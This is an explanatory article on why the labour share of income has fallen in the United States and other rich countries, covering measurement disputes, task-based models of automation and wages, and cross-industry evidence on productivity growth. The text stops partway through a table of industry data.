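# Technology and the falling labour share of income: evidence from industry productivity growth, and whether the fall lasts

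## What the labour share measures and how far it has fallen

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay. Economists calculate it for a firm, an industry or a country by dividing the pay of employees and the self-employed by value added. Value added is the value of a producer's output minus the goods and services it buys from others. A bakery that sells $500,000 of bread in a year and spends $200,000 on flour, electricity and delivery has a value added of $300,000. If it pays its staff $180,000 in wages and benefits, its labour share is 60 percent. The other 40 percent covers interest, taxes on production, wear on the ovens and the owner's profit.

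For much of the twentieth century, economists treated a country's labour share as nearly constant. Since about 1980 it has fallen in the United States and many other rich countries. Labour shares and hours have also fallen in industries with faster productivity growth, relative to other industries, which suggests that technology may be one cause. Other possible causes are offshoring, the power of some firms to charge well above their costs, and the build-up of capital. Economists also disagree about whether a technological shock lowers the share permanently or only temporarily. The size of the measured fall depends a good deal on what counts as pay and which measure of income it is divided by.

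### The arithmetic

Let W be average hourly pay, L hours worked, P the price of output and Y its quantity. Then:

labour share = (W × L) ÷ (P × Y)

The labour share is the wage bill (hours times hourly pay) divided by value added. It falls whenever the wage bill grows more slowly than value added, which can happen while pay is rising. If hourly pay rises 2 percent and value added per hour rises 3 percent, a labour share of 60 percent falls to 59.4 percent.

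Researchers often give such changes in log points. A log point is a change of 0.01 in a natural logarithm, which is close to 1 percent when the change is small but differs from a percentage point. A labour share that goes from 64.6 to 58.3 percent has fallen by 6.3 percentage points, by 9.8 percent, and by 10.3 log points. Log changes are convenient because they add up exactly, so the log change in the labour share equals the log change in hourly pay plus the log change in hours minus the log change in value added.

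Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth of output that growth in labour and capital inputs does not account for. Economists obtain it by subtraction, weighting each input by its share of income:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

If output grows 3 log points a year, hours grow 1, capital grows 4 and the labour share is 0.6, TFP growth is 3 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 log points. This remainder reflects better technology and anything else the inputs miss, including errors in measuring them. The labour share is itself one of the weights, but TFP is still useful for studying why the share moves because small changes in the weight have little effect. With a labour share of 0.58 instead of 0.6, TFP growth would be 0.74 log points. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, found that the recent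 movement in income shares leaves estimates of American TFP growth almost unchanged.

### The supposed constancy

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 of the "remarkable constancy" of labour's share and called it "a bit of a miracle". Nicholas Kaldor, writing in 1957 and 1961, listed this constancy among the basic facts about economic growth. Macroeconomists then built it into their models. The Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard formula linking output to capital and labour, yields a constant labour share in competitive markets however much capital accumulates.

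Other economists contested Kaldor's claim from the start, and the labour share's constancy was partly luck. Elsby and colleagues show that the payroll share of American nonfarm businesses (the pay of employees alone, divided by value added) was 56.8 percent in 1948 and 57.4 percent in 1987. Over those years activity moved from manufacturing to services, which at the time paid out less of their value added to employees. This shift alone would have cut the payroll share by 2.7 percentage points, but rising payroll shares within industries happened to offset it. The extreme case was education and health services, where the payroll share rose from 50.0 to 83.7 percent.

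### The American record

The most quoted American series comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and covers the nonfarm business sector from 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts a version in which the labour share peaks at 66.2 percent in the last quarter of 1960 and reaches 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, with most readings since 2010 between 54 and 57 percent. The share then fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

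The labour share in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.6 percent below its level a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series updated on November 5. With the share near 54 percent, that is a fall of a little under one percentage point. The year-on-year falls were 0.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.8 percent in the second.

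BLS revises its labour share estimates as better data come in. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 from the preliminary estimates, and BLS later lowered this to 53.7. A new low by a tenth of a point is therefore weak evidence of a fall on its own, but a run of new lows is stronger evidence. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, and Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) gave a first estimate of 52.9 percent for the second quarter of 2026.

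Revisions to the national accounts can change the whole series. In the data that Elsby and colleagues used in 2013, the BLS labour share averaged 64.6 percent from 1948 to 1987 and 58.3 percent from 2010 to 2012. The current series has mostly lower values for the years since 2010, so subtracting today's 52.8 from the old 64.6 would compare figures from different versions of the series. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, does something close to this by comparing the 2026 figure with 63.9 percent for early 2000, taken from a 2017 BLS page. Starting in 2000 also makes the fall look larger, because many employees of technology firms and investment banks exercised stock options around then, which the national accounts generally count as pay in the year of exercise. Those industries made up about 7 percent of nonfarm business value added, yet Elsby and colleagues attribute to them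 roughly half of the rise and fall in the payroll share between 1998 and 2003. In information and data processing, recorded pay peaked at 181 percent of value added.

A second official measure is employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes that production in the country generates. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports from Commerce Department data that this share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. In theory, gross domestic income equals gross domestic product (GDP), about $33 trillion, so one percentage point is worth about $330 billion a year.

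| Measure | Pay in the numerator | Denominator | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS labour share | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Value added of the nonfarm business sector | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Employee compensation share | Employees' pay and benefits | Gross domestic income of the whole economy | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Payroll share | Employees' pay and benefits | Value added of the nonfarm business sector | 53.3% (average of 2010–12, in 2013 data) |

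The BLS figure is the higher of the two current ones partly because it counts the self-employed. The denominators also differ. Gross domestic income includes government, where nearly all value added is pay, and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, where almost none is. The nonfarm business sector excludes both. Both figures are valid, but they are not interchangeable, and the gap between them in any quarter is not evidence that the labour share has changed.

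News outlets often confuse these measures. Reuters described the BLS measure as a share of GDP in August and as a share of national income in November, in *Fed's Barr* (2026). National income is a third quantity, which excludes depreciation, the wearing-out of capital. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) applied the December figure to "all US workers", although employee compensation leaves out the self-employed. Earlier, in covering an analysis by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, Common Dreams gave a second-quarter figure of 54.7 percent "of national income", nearly two points above the BLS figure for that quarter. Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026) is one of the few reports to name the BLS denominator correctly, as the sector's current-dollar value added.

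Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls, so headlines about workers "getting less" can mislead. In its August release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that hourly compensation grew 2.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and output per hour grew 1.4 percent, so the labour cost of a unit of output rose 1.3 percent. The labour share is this unit cost divided by the price of output, and it fell because the prices businesses received rose faster than their unit labour costs. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly compensation fell 3.1 percent in the quarter. Over the year it fell only 0.1 percent, while the labour share fell by roughly a point.

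### Whether AI is behind the record low

Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the record low in the US labour share is mostly due to causes other than AI. He argued in September 2026 that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after firms overstaffed in the wake of the pandemic. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports this argument and Daco's view that the share could fall below 50 percent.

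The long record supports Daco on most of the decline, since the BLS measure was already between 54 and 57 percent for most of the 2010s. The last year is harder to judge. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr says the fall began in 2001, became faster after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Businesses were also adopting AI in earnest over the past year. Reuters reports that Barr sees "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but also signs that AI is replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers.

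Neither Daco nor Barr estimates the effect of AI separately from that of other automation, and output per hour for the whole economy cannot be used to separate them. Daco also says that AI's main effect so far has been to concentrate more business in large firms. If so, AI could already be lowering the labour share by raising profits, without having replaced many workers.

### Other rich countries

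The labour share has also fallen outside the United States. Across 19 rich countries combined, it rose during the 1970s, turned down in the 1980s and fell fastest in the 2000s. The timing varied by country. Elsby and colleagues cite work by Olivier Blanchard on continental Europe, where labour shares were already declining between 1980 and 1995, while in the United States the clear downward trend began only in the late 1980s and steepened after 2000. This pattern is hard to explain by American institutions alone, or by a theory in which labour shares move together in every country.

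### How much of the fall comes from the bookkeeping

The self-employed pose the oldest of the measurement problems. A plumber with a van and a workshop earns one income, part of it pay for work and part of it a return on the van and the workshop, and no ledger separates the two. BLS gets round this by assuming that an hour of self-employed work earns what an hour of payroll work earns. The labour share then follows from the payroll share:

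labour share = payroll share × (1 + self-employed hours ÷ payroll hours)

In 2012 the self-employed worked 8.5 percent of all hours, or 0.093 hours for every payroll hour, so the formula raised the payroll share of 53.3 percent to a labour share of 58.3 percent. They had worked about 14 percent of hours in 1948, and the formula added less as self-employment shrank.

Elsby and colleagues compared the pay that the formula assigns to the self-employed with the incomes that business owners actually received. Between 1948–87 and 2010–12 the BLS labour share fell 6.4 percentage points and the payroll share 3.9. The other 2.5 points come from the assigned pay. Yet the recorded income of unincorporated businesses fell only 0.6 points, from 9.0 to 8.4 percent of value added. For 1987 the formula put the labour income of the self-employed at 121 percent of everything their businesses earned, which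 is impossible because it would make their capital income negative. By 2012 the figure was 55 percent.

There are other ways to split the plumber's income between labour and capital. Assuming that the van earns the same return as capital elsewhere, and counting the rest as pay, gives a fall in the labour share of 3.6 points. Assuming that self-employment income divides between labour and capital as income does in the whole economy gives 4.7 points. Counting all of it as labour income gives 4.5. On this basis, Elsby and colleagues conclude that about a third of the published fall is an artefact of the BLS method. The correction matters most for the 1980s, when the BLS series was too high. From the mid-1990s on, the BLS series and the first two alternatives are close together, so all three show the steep decline after 2000.

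Some of a fall in the labour share can reflect higher depreciation. Value added is gross, meaning that it includes the money firms must set aside to replace worn-out equipment, which nobody can spend as income. Suppose pay falls from 60 to 57 percent of value added while depreciation rises from 12 to 16 percent, as might happen when firms switch from long-lived buildings to computers that last four years. The gross labour share falls by three points, but the net share, which is pay divided by what remains after depreciation, only falls from 68.2 to 67.9 percent. Something similar happened in the United States, where rent, interest and depreciation together rose from 12.4 to 16.4 percent of nonfarm business value added, according to Elsby and colleagues. That rise was about as large as the fall in the payroll share, while profits rose by only half a point. How much of the fall a net measure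 would remove depends on how much of that rise was depreciation.

Housing affects some measures of the labour share much more than others. A house generates rent with almost no labour, so when rents rise relative to other prices, the labour share of the whole economy falls even if employers change nothing. In a 2015 study of large rich economies, Matthew Rognlie found that the long-run increase since 1948 in capital's share of net income came entirely from housing. Outside housing, capital's net share fell until the 1970s and then recovered, so whether it shows a rise depends on the starting year. Rising rents have little effect on the BLS series, because the nonfarm business sector excludes owner-occupied homes, but they do lower the share of employee compensation in gross domestic income.

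The most consequential dispute is over how to treat intellectual property. Statisticians used to count a company's research as a running cost. They now count it as investment, which increases value added, and they assign the whole increase to the owners of capital. Under the old rule, a firm with value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 had a labour share of 60 percent. If that firm does research worth 10, its value added under the new rule is 110 and its labour share is 54.5 percent, although its workers' pay is unchanged. As research and software grow relative to the rest of the economy, the measured labour share gradually falls.

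Elsby and colleagues judged that the American revision of 2013, which extended this treatment, had little effect on the trend, partly because a change in accounting for pensions raised measured pay at the same time. In 2020, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng removed all intellectual property from investment, including the software that earlier revisions had added, and found that the American decline disappears. Their finding does not fully debunk the decline, because firms own their patents and code and earn money from them. It shows that the fall depends on giving all of that income to capital, when some of it arguably belongs to the people who did the research.

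Tax law has also blurred the line between pay and profit. Many American doctors, lawyers and dealership owners run companies whose profits pass straight to their personal tax returns, and they often owe less tax if they take their earnings as profit rather than salary. In 2022, Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick used tax records to attribute about a third of the fall in the labour share of American corporations since 1978 to this shift.

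These corrections can't be added together because they start from different series and different years, and they overlap. The owner of a software company, for example, can appear in several of them at once. Barr seems right that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, and that a downward trend remains after adjustment. The result of Koh and colleagues is the main challenge to that view.

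A chief executive's salary counts as labour income in the accounts, just as a cleaner's does. In 1948 the bottom 90 percent of employees earned 75 percent of all payroll compensation, and by 2010 they earned 54 percent. Elsby and colleagues conclude that rising pay at the very top kept the labour share from falling further, so the share going to ordinary workers fell by more than any headline measure.

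### Where the fall happened

Because the labour income of the self-employed is so hard to measure, Elsby and colleagues used the payroll share for the rest of their analysis. It fell from 57.4 percent in 1987 to 53.7 percent in 2011. Nearly all of the drop came from lower payroll shares within industries rather than from a changing mix of industries, and three sectors account for almost all of it.

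| Sector | Payroll share, 1987 (%) | Payroll share, 2011 (%) | Contribution to the change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-durable goods manufacturing | 62.3 | 40.4 | −1.6 |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 78.7 | 68.4 | −1.0 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 58.2 | 53.8 | −0.9 |
| Information | 47.8 | 42.5 | −0.3 |
| Natural resources and mining | 42.4 | 32.2 | −0.2 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 65.7 | 62.1 | −0.1 |
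| Construction | 72.6 | 72.4 | 0.0 |
| Financial activities | 24.8 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| Education and health services | 85.0 | 86.3 | +0.1 |
| Professional and business services | 70.9 | 72.5 | +0.2 |
| Other services | 64.9 | 70.0 | +0.2 |

Non-durable manufacturing, which makes goods such as food, chemicals and clothing, produced about 8 percent of nonfarm business value added in 1987 but contributed over two fifths of the fall in the labour share. In most service sectors, the labour share held steady or rose slightly. Any explanation for these years has to account for why the labour share changed so much in manufacturing and trade but so little in hospitals and law firms.

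Elsby and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall. The first was that cheaper machines had led firms to replace workers. This requires the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the capital-labour ratio when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital, to be above one. With a value of 1.25, at the high end of published estimates, effective capital per effective hour of work would have had to at least double to lower the labour share by 8 percent. But capital per hour grew more slowly after 2000, just as the labour share began its steepest fall, and growth in hourly pay slowed sharply when under this explanation it should have sped up. Comparing industries by how much their equipment prices had changed also gave the idea little support. They reached no conclusion about falling union membership, because the statistical relation was too imprecise to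 rule out either a large effect or a small one.

Imports explain the fall far better. The payroll share fell most in the industries where exposure to imports rose most, and this relation could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points that the payroll share lost over a quarter of a century. The proposed mechanism is offshoring of the labour-intensive stages of production. Suppose a manufacturer with a value added of 100 and a wage bill of 60 closes an assembly line whose workers earn 25, and buys the same assembly abroad for 20. Its domestic value added falls to 80 and its wage bill to 35, so its labour share drops from 60 to 44 percent without any new machinery.

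Elsby and colleagues call offshoring a "leading potential explanation", and they are right to be cautious, because their estimate scales up a correlation across industries to the whole economy. Manufacturing faced the most import competition but also installed the most robots, so this comparison can attribute the effects of automation to trade. Their data also stop around 2011, so their evidence for offshoring does not cover the drop since the pandemic.

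## When technical progress lowers the labour share, and what that does to wages

Technology can improve without lowering the labour share. American output per hour grew a great deal between 1948 and 1987, yet the payroll share ended the period within a percentage point of where it began. To attribute the later fall to technology, economists therefore have to explain what kind of technology lowers the share. Their older approach is to compare the quantities of capital and labour, each adjusted for its efficiency. A newer approach is to examine which tasks machines take over from people. The two approaches can give different predictions for wages.

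### Progress that leaves the share unchanged

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, output is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where K is capital, L is hours worked, A is the level of TFP and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, firms hire until the last hour of work adds as much to output as it costs. Under this formula an extra hour adds (1 − a) × Y/L, so total pay is (1 − a) × Y and the labour share is 1 − a, whatever the values of A, K and L. If a is 0.35 and an hour of work produces $100, workers receive $65. A technology that doubles A raises output per hour to $200 and hourly pay to $130, and the labour share is still 65 percent.

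Extra capital does not change the labour share because the return on capital falls relative to wages by the same percentage as capital per hour worked rises. In other words, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is one.

### Effective capital and effective labour

A more general formula allows σ to take any constant value. Let C be effective capital (the quantity of capital times its efficiency) and H effective labour (hours times their efficiency). Then:

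Y = [a × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, their shares are:

capital share = a × (C/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

labour share = (1−a) × (H/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

Dividing one by the other removes Y:

capital share ÷ labour share = [a/(1−a)] × (C/H)^((σ−1)/σ)

The shares therefore depend on the ratio of effective capital to effective labour and on whether σ is above or below one. Suppose the labour share is 65 percent, so that capital's share is 0.538 times labour's, and the ratio of effective capital to effective labour rises by 50 percent.

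| σ | Factor by which the ratio of shares changes | New labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.5^0.2 = 1.084 | 63.1% |
| 1 | 1.5^0 = 1 | 65.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.5^(−0.667) = 0.763 | 70.9% |

If machines and people were perfect substitutes, adding machines would not lower the return on each machine relative to wages, so capital's share would grow with the number of machines. If every machine needed exactly one operator and there were more machines than operators, the spare machines would be worthless. The return on all machines would then drop to zero, and all the income would go to labour.

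Technical progress raises C, H or both. Capital-augmenting progress raises C by letting a given stock of machines do the work of a larger stock. Labour-augmenting progress raises H by letting a given number of hours do the work of more hours. If C and H rise by the same percentage, the shares do not change, whatever the value of σ. They also stay constant if the efficiency of labour and capital per hour both grow 2 percent a year. A long period of stable labour shares therefore does not prove that σ equals one.

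In *Recent Declines in Labor's Share in US Income*, Lawrence (2015) describes two ways the labour share can fall. Either σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above one and effective capital has grown faster than effective labour, or σ is below one and effective labour has grown faster. Elsby and colleagues tested a version of the first explanation and found too little growth in capital to support it. Lawrence argues for the second, which fits the many American estimates of σ below one.

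Lawrence's explanation can hold even when firms are adding capital. Suppose σ is 0.6, capital per hour rises by 20 percent and the efficiency of labour rises by 50 percent. Effective capital per unit of effective labour then falls by 20 percent, and the labour share falls from 65 to 61.5 percent. On this account, more investment would raise the labour share, whereas one would expect it to lower the share if machines simply replaced workers.

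Labour-augmenting progress raises the marginal product of labour (the output added by one more hour) by more than that of capital only when σ is above one. When σ is below one, more efficient labour makes capital relatively scarce, so the marginal product of capital rises by more. Lawrence describes labour-augmenting progress as the kind that raises labour's marginal product by more, but his own explanation depends on the case where σ is below one.

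In the example with more efficient labour, output per hour rises by 38 percent and hourly pay by 31 percent, so workers gain even though their share falls. Capital-augmenting progress always raises pay in this framework, so it is a poor description of a robot that replaces a welder. The formula treats the robot as an improvement to existing machinery and cannot represent the loss of the welder's job.

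### Tasks that move from people to machines

The task model treats making a product as a set of tasks. Making a smartphone, for example, involves designing it, producing the chips, assembling the parts and keeping the accounts. Firms give each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. If tasks are of equal value and people do 60 of every 100, the labour share is 60 percent. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the model to separate the effects of automation from those of other technology, and *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives a fuller version.

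Automation enters the model as a new ability. A machine that could not weld at all becomes able to weld, and if it costs less than the welder, the firm switches. This has two effects on workers:

- The displacement effect is the loss of labour share when machines take over tasks that people did. If machines take over 3 of the 60 tasks, the labour share falls to 57 percent.
- The productivity effect comes from the lower cost of those tasks. The product becomes cheaper to make, output expands, and firms need more labour for the tasks that people still do.

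New technology can also create tasks in which people have the advantage. The resulting gain in labour share is called the reinstatement effect. For example, radiography created the occupation of radiologist, and smartphones with satellite positioning made app-based delivery work possible. If new tasks arrive fast enough, they can offset automation's effect on the labour share.

According to Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, automation lowers the labour share of the firms and industries that adopt it, whatever the value of σ. The elasticity σ describes how firms respond when wages or machine prices change, but automation changes what machines can do at any given price. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the automated ones also become a smaller part of total costs, which makes the fall smaller but does not reverse it. So finding σ below one is not evidence against automation as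 the cause of a falling labour share. Restrepo adds that it is harder to tell whether automation raises or lowers the whole economy's labour share, because it also changes wages and moves business between firms and industries.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare automation with other kinds of technical progress. The results in the table apply when tasks are complements, meaning that cheaper output from one task raises the value of the others.

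| Kind of progress | Example | Labour share | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | A robot takes over welding | Falls | Rises on average, but can fall for the displaced |
| New tasks for people | Radiology | Rises | Rises |
| Better tools for tasks people already do | A better drill | Little change | Can fall for the tool's users and rises for others |
| Better machines for tasks machines already do | New inventory software replaces old | Rises slightly | Rises for everyone |

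A technology that "augments" workers doesn't necessarily raise their pay. If a drill lets carpenters make twice as many holes but customers want few extra ones, the price of drilling falls and most of the benefit goes to people other than the carpenters.

Offshoring works like automation in this model. Whether a firm sends assembly to Vietnam or buys a robot to do it, the firm takes the task away from American workers and lowers its cost. As long as trade is balanced, the effects on those workers are the same. We therefore can't tell offshoring from automation by looking only at a fall in an industry's labour share.

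### From the share to the wage

By definition, average hourly pay equals the labour share times output per hour, whatever causes either to change. If the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent while output per hour rises 10 percent, pay rises 4.5 percent (1.10 × 57/60 = 1.045). With the same fall in the share, pay would fall only if output per hour rose by less than 5.3 percent.

The identity measures pay in units of what the economy produces. If consumer prices rise 2 percent more than the prices of that output, the 4.5 percent gain in pay lets workers buy only 2.5 percent more.

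*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) expresses wage growth as the growth in output per worker (the productivity effect) minus the rate at which labour's share falls (the displacement effect). In the paper, wages fall when AI is a perfect substitute for labour and rise when the two are complements, although labour's share falls in both cases.

Lawrence uses the relation to estimate what American workers lost. Labour's share of net national factor income (the income of labour and capital after depreciation) fell by 5.1 percentage points between 2000 and 2014. If hourly compensation had grown as fast as this income per hour worked, it would have been 7.2 percent higher in 2014. But this assumes that output per hour would have been the same if the share had not fallen. If the technology that lowered the share also raised output per hour, the loss was smaller and may have been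 zero.

How much automation raises output depends on how much cost it saves. The table applies the simplest form of Acemoglu and colleagues' model to a hypothetical economy with a labour share of 60 percent, where production workers receive a third of all pay and machines take over 2 percent of their tasks. This form assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one, everyone stays employed, and nobody can move into another group's tasks.

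| | Machines cost 5% less than the workers | Machines cost 90% less than the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% → 59.6% | 60% → 59.6% |
| Output per hour | +0.7% | +2.2% |
| Average hourly pay | +0.03% | +1.6% |
| Pay of production workers | −1.3% | +0.2% |
| Pay of other workers | +0.7% | +2.2% |

The labour share falls equally in both cases, but workers do far better when the machines are much cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with small cost savings "so-so". It displaces as many people as automation with large savings, but creates almost none of the extra demand that could make up for it. In this example, production workers break even only when the machines do the work for about an eighth of what the workers cost. Among machines that take over the same tasks, those that save the least therefore do the most harm to wages, contrary to the usual intuition that the most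 impressive machines are the most dangerous.

In practice, displaced workers look for other jobs, which spreads the loss. A welder who becomes a warehouse worker earns more than if welding were the only option, but also pushes down pay in warehouses. Restrepo concludes that a group's real wage falls only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. If workers could move for a tiny pay cut, all wages would rise together.

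American wages fit the displacement part of the model. Acemoglu and colleagues divided workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and birthplace, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell 12 percent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2 percent. When a group gained 10 percent more new tasks, its relative wage rose 8.5 percent. These comparisons between groups leave out any gain from automation that all groups share, so a group whose relative wage fell 12 percent did not necessarily become 12 percent poorer.

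### When average pay can fall

The average wage rises in both columns of the last table because of assumptions about the economy. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, give a short proof for an economy that makes a single good. Total pay is what remains of output after firms have paid for materials and for the use of capital:

total pay = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital

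Better technology produces more from the same inputs. Firms also buy more machines, but the last machine adds as much to output as it costs to use, so buying it does not reduce workers' income. All of the initial gain therefore goes to labour, and average pay rises by the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the labour share. With a labour share of 60 percent, a 1 percent gain in TFP raises average pay by about 1.7 percent. The labour share can still fall, because the new machines add to capital income.

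The proof requires constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), perfect competition and a fixed interest rate. Each can fail:

- If robots need a scarce mineral, the mine's owners may take the gain.
- If new technology helps firms raise their markups (price divided by the cost of producing one more unit), the gain may go to profit.
- If firms' demand for machines pushes up interest rates, the owners of existing capital earn more at workers' expense. In an economy whose capital is worth three years of output, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate takes 3 percent of output from labour. A technology that raised TFP by less than 3 percent would then lower average pay.

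For an economy with many goods, Caselli and Manning must also assume that the prices of investment goods do not rise relative to those of consumer goods. Most data suggest that these relative prices have fallen. Their results also compare economies that have finished adjusting, so a worker could lose for years during the adjustment even if average pay ends up higher.

Some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a strong union or because the employer pays more to keep staff. Firms have the most to gain from automating these jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) show that workers then lose the extra pay as well as their tasks, which makes their wage losses larger. Firms also automate too many of these jobs, because the extra pay makes labour more expensive to the firm than it is to society.

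Automation can even lower output in a competitive economy if it changes what people choose to learn. In the model in *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), workers must do junior tasks before senior ones. Suppose juniors earn 40 and seniors 60, and a machine slightly cheaper than a junior pushes junior pay down to 38. Senior pay rises to about 62.1 because seniors now work with more junior output. Total career pay hardly changes, but more of it comes later. If the interest rate between youth and middle age is 50 percent, the career's present value to a young person falls from 80 to 79.4. Some people therefore choose work that needs no experience, and long-run output falls because they would have produced more in the career they gave up.

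This harm occurs only when the savings are small. Asriyan and colleagues apply the model to robots in the United States and find that realistic savings raise total output, counting what people produce outside the labour force. But so many people leave the labour force that almost none of the growth shows up in GDP. They also find that employment fell more in industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks, and that the pay gap between younger and older workers widened in those industries.

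Wages can also stall without falling. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating data makes machines steadily more productive while labour moves into a shrinking set of tasks. If tasks are not strong enough substitutes for each other, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel exactly and wages stop growing.

### The labour share that maximises wages

If a lower labour share can come with higher output, some level of the share must give the highest average wage. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and B. N. Kausik, an independent researcher, tried to locate it. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, begin with the wage identity but let output per hour depend on the share itself:

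hourly pay = s × y(k, s)

Here s is the labour share, k is capital per hour and y is output per hour. Each value of s represents a different technology, in which machines do more or fewer of the tasks. Raising s gives workers a larger part of output, but may also reduce output. Pay is highest where a 1 percent rise in the share lowers output per hour by exactly 1 percent.

Autor and Kausik prove that, under constant returns and competition, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per hour. To show that there is a single maximum strictly between 0 and 1, they also assume that wages have at least one turning point in that range and that output has the curvature needed for a maximum there. Without those assumptions, the wage-maximising share could be 0 or 1.

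Automation raises pay when there is plenty of capital to put to work and lowers it when there is little. In a simple version of the model, y = k^(1−s), wages are highest when the labour share, s, equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per worker, k. If k is 10, this wage-maximising share is 43 percent, and a fall in the labour share from 60 to 57 percent raises pay by 1.8 percent. If k is 3, the wage-maximising share is 91 percent, and the same fall lowers pay by 1.8 percent.

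Autor and Kausik estimated σ by fitting the constant-elasticity formula to output per hour, after removing the contribution of TFP. Their estimate for the United States is 0.92, based on data from 1954 to 2019. Their pooled estimate for Japan, the United Kingdom and nine EU countries is 0.72, with a wide margin of error, based on data from 1995 to 2020 or 2021.

They conclude that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. Judged by the effect on wages, the gap is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (about 0.6 of a percentage point) would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. On this estimate, the fall in the labour share accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which reduced wage growth by an amount equal to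 about 6 percent of the growth observed.

Autor and Kausik say that many workers' pay can fall even as the average wage rises, and that a larger capital share widens inequality because few people own much capital. They point to Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a way to spread capital income more widely. They also say that their result does not apply if market power caused the fall in the labour share. When firms raise markups and output per hour stays the same, a drop in the labour share from 60 to 57 percent cuts pay by 5 percent.

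A more basic problem is that the estimates depend on the unit used to measure capital. In the simple version, a 1 percent fall in the labour share changes pay by (s × ln k − 1) percent. With a labour share (s) of 0.62 and capital per hour (k) of $250, pay rises by 2.4 percent, the same as the published American figure. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.25 and the formula gives a fall of 1.9 percent. The sign changes because the calculation holds TFP fixed while the labour share changes, and what counts as fixed depends on the unit.

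Measuring capital in dollars also in effect assumes that automation is extremely productive. With $250 of capital per hour, the simple version implies that moving 1 percent of all tasks from people to machines raises output per hour by about 5.5 percent, even with no new capital. In the task model, a gain that large would require machines to do those tasks at about 1/250 of the cost of the workers. Firms will adopt a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker, so there is no reason to expect savings that large.

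The general theorem does not depend on these estimates, and a falling labour share can go with rising pay. But the claim that the share is too high in all twelve countries and the 16 percent figure both need separate evidence on how much output automation adds.

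## What happens inside industries whose productivity rises

In the task model, automation raises an industry's productivity and lowers its labour share. If much technical progress takes this form, labour shares should fall most where productivity rises fastest. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, tested this on 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They found when an industry's total factor productivity (TFP) rises, its labour share, hours and total pay fall relative to other industries. The pattern is clear from the 1980s on but not in the 1970s. TFP growth also includes much besides automation.

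### The raw pattern

Autor and Anna Salomons, an economist at Utrecht University, used EU KLEMS, a database that makes national figures for output, hours, pay and capital comparable. They covered fourteen western European countries plus Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States. They left out farming, public administration and private households but kept schools and hospitals. They calculated the labour share by dividing the pay of employees and the self-employed by value added. They stopped at 2007 because later releases define industries differently.

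The table gives average annual changes for eight of the industries, in log points.

| Industry | TFP | Hours | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and optical equipment | +4.49 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Chemicals | +3.19 | −0.78 | −0.44 |
| Post and telecommunications | +3.04 | +0.52 | −1.18 |
| Textiles, clothing and leather | +2.07 | −3.96 | +0.18 |
| Retail | +1.18 | +0.73 | −0.16 |
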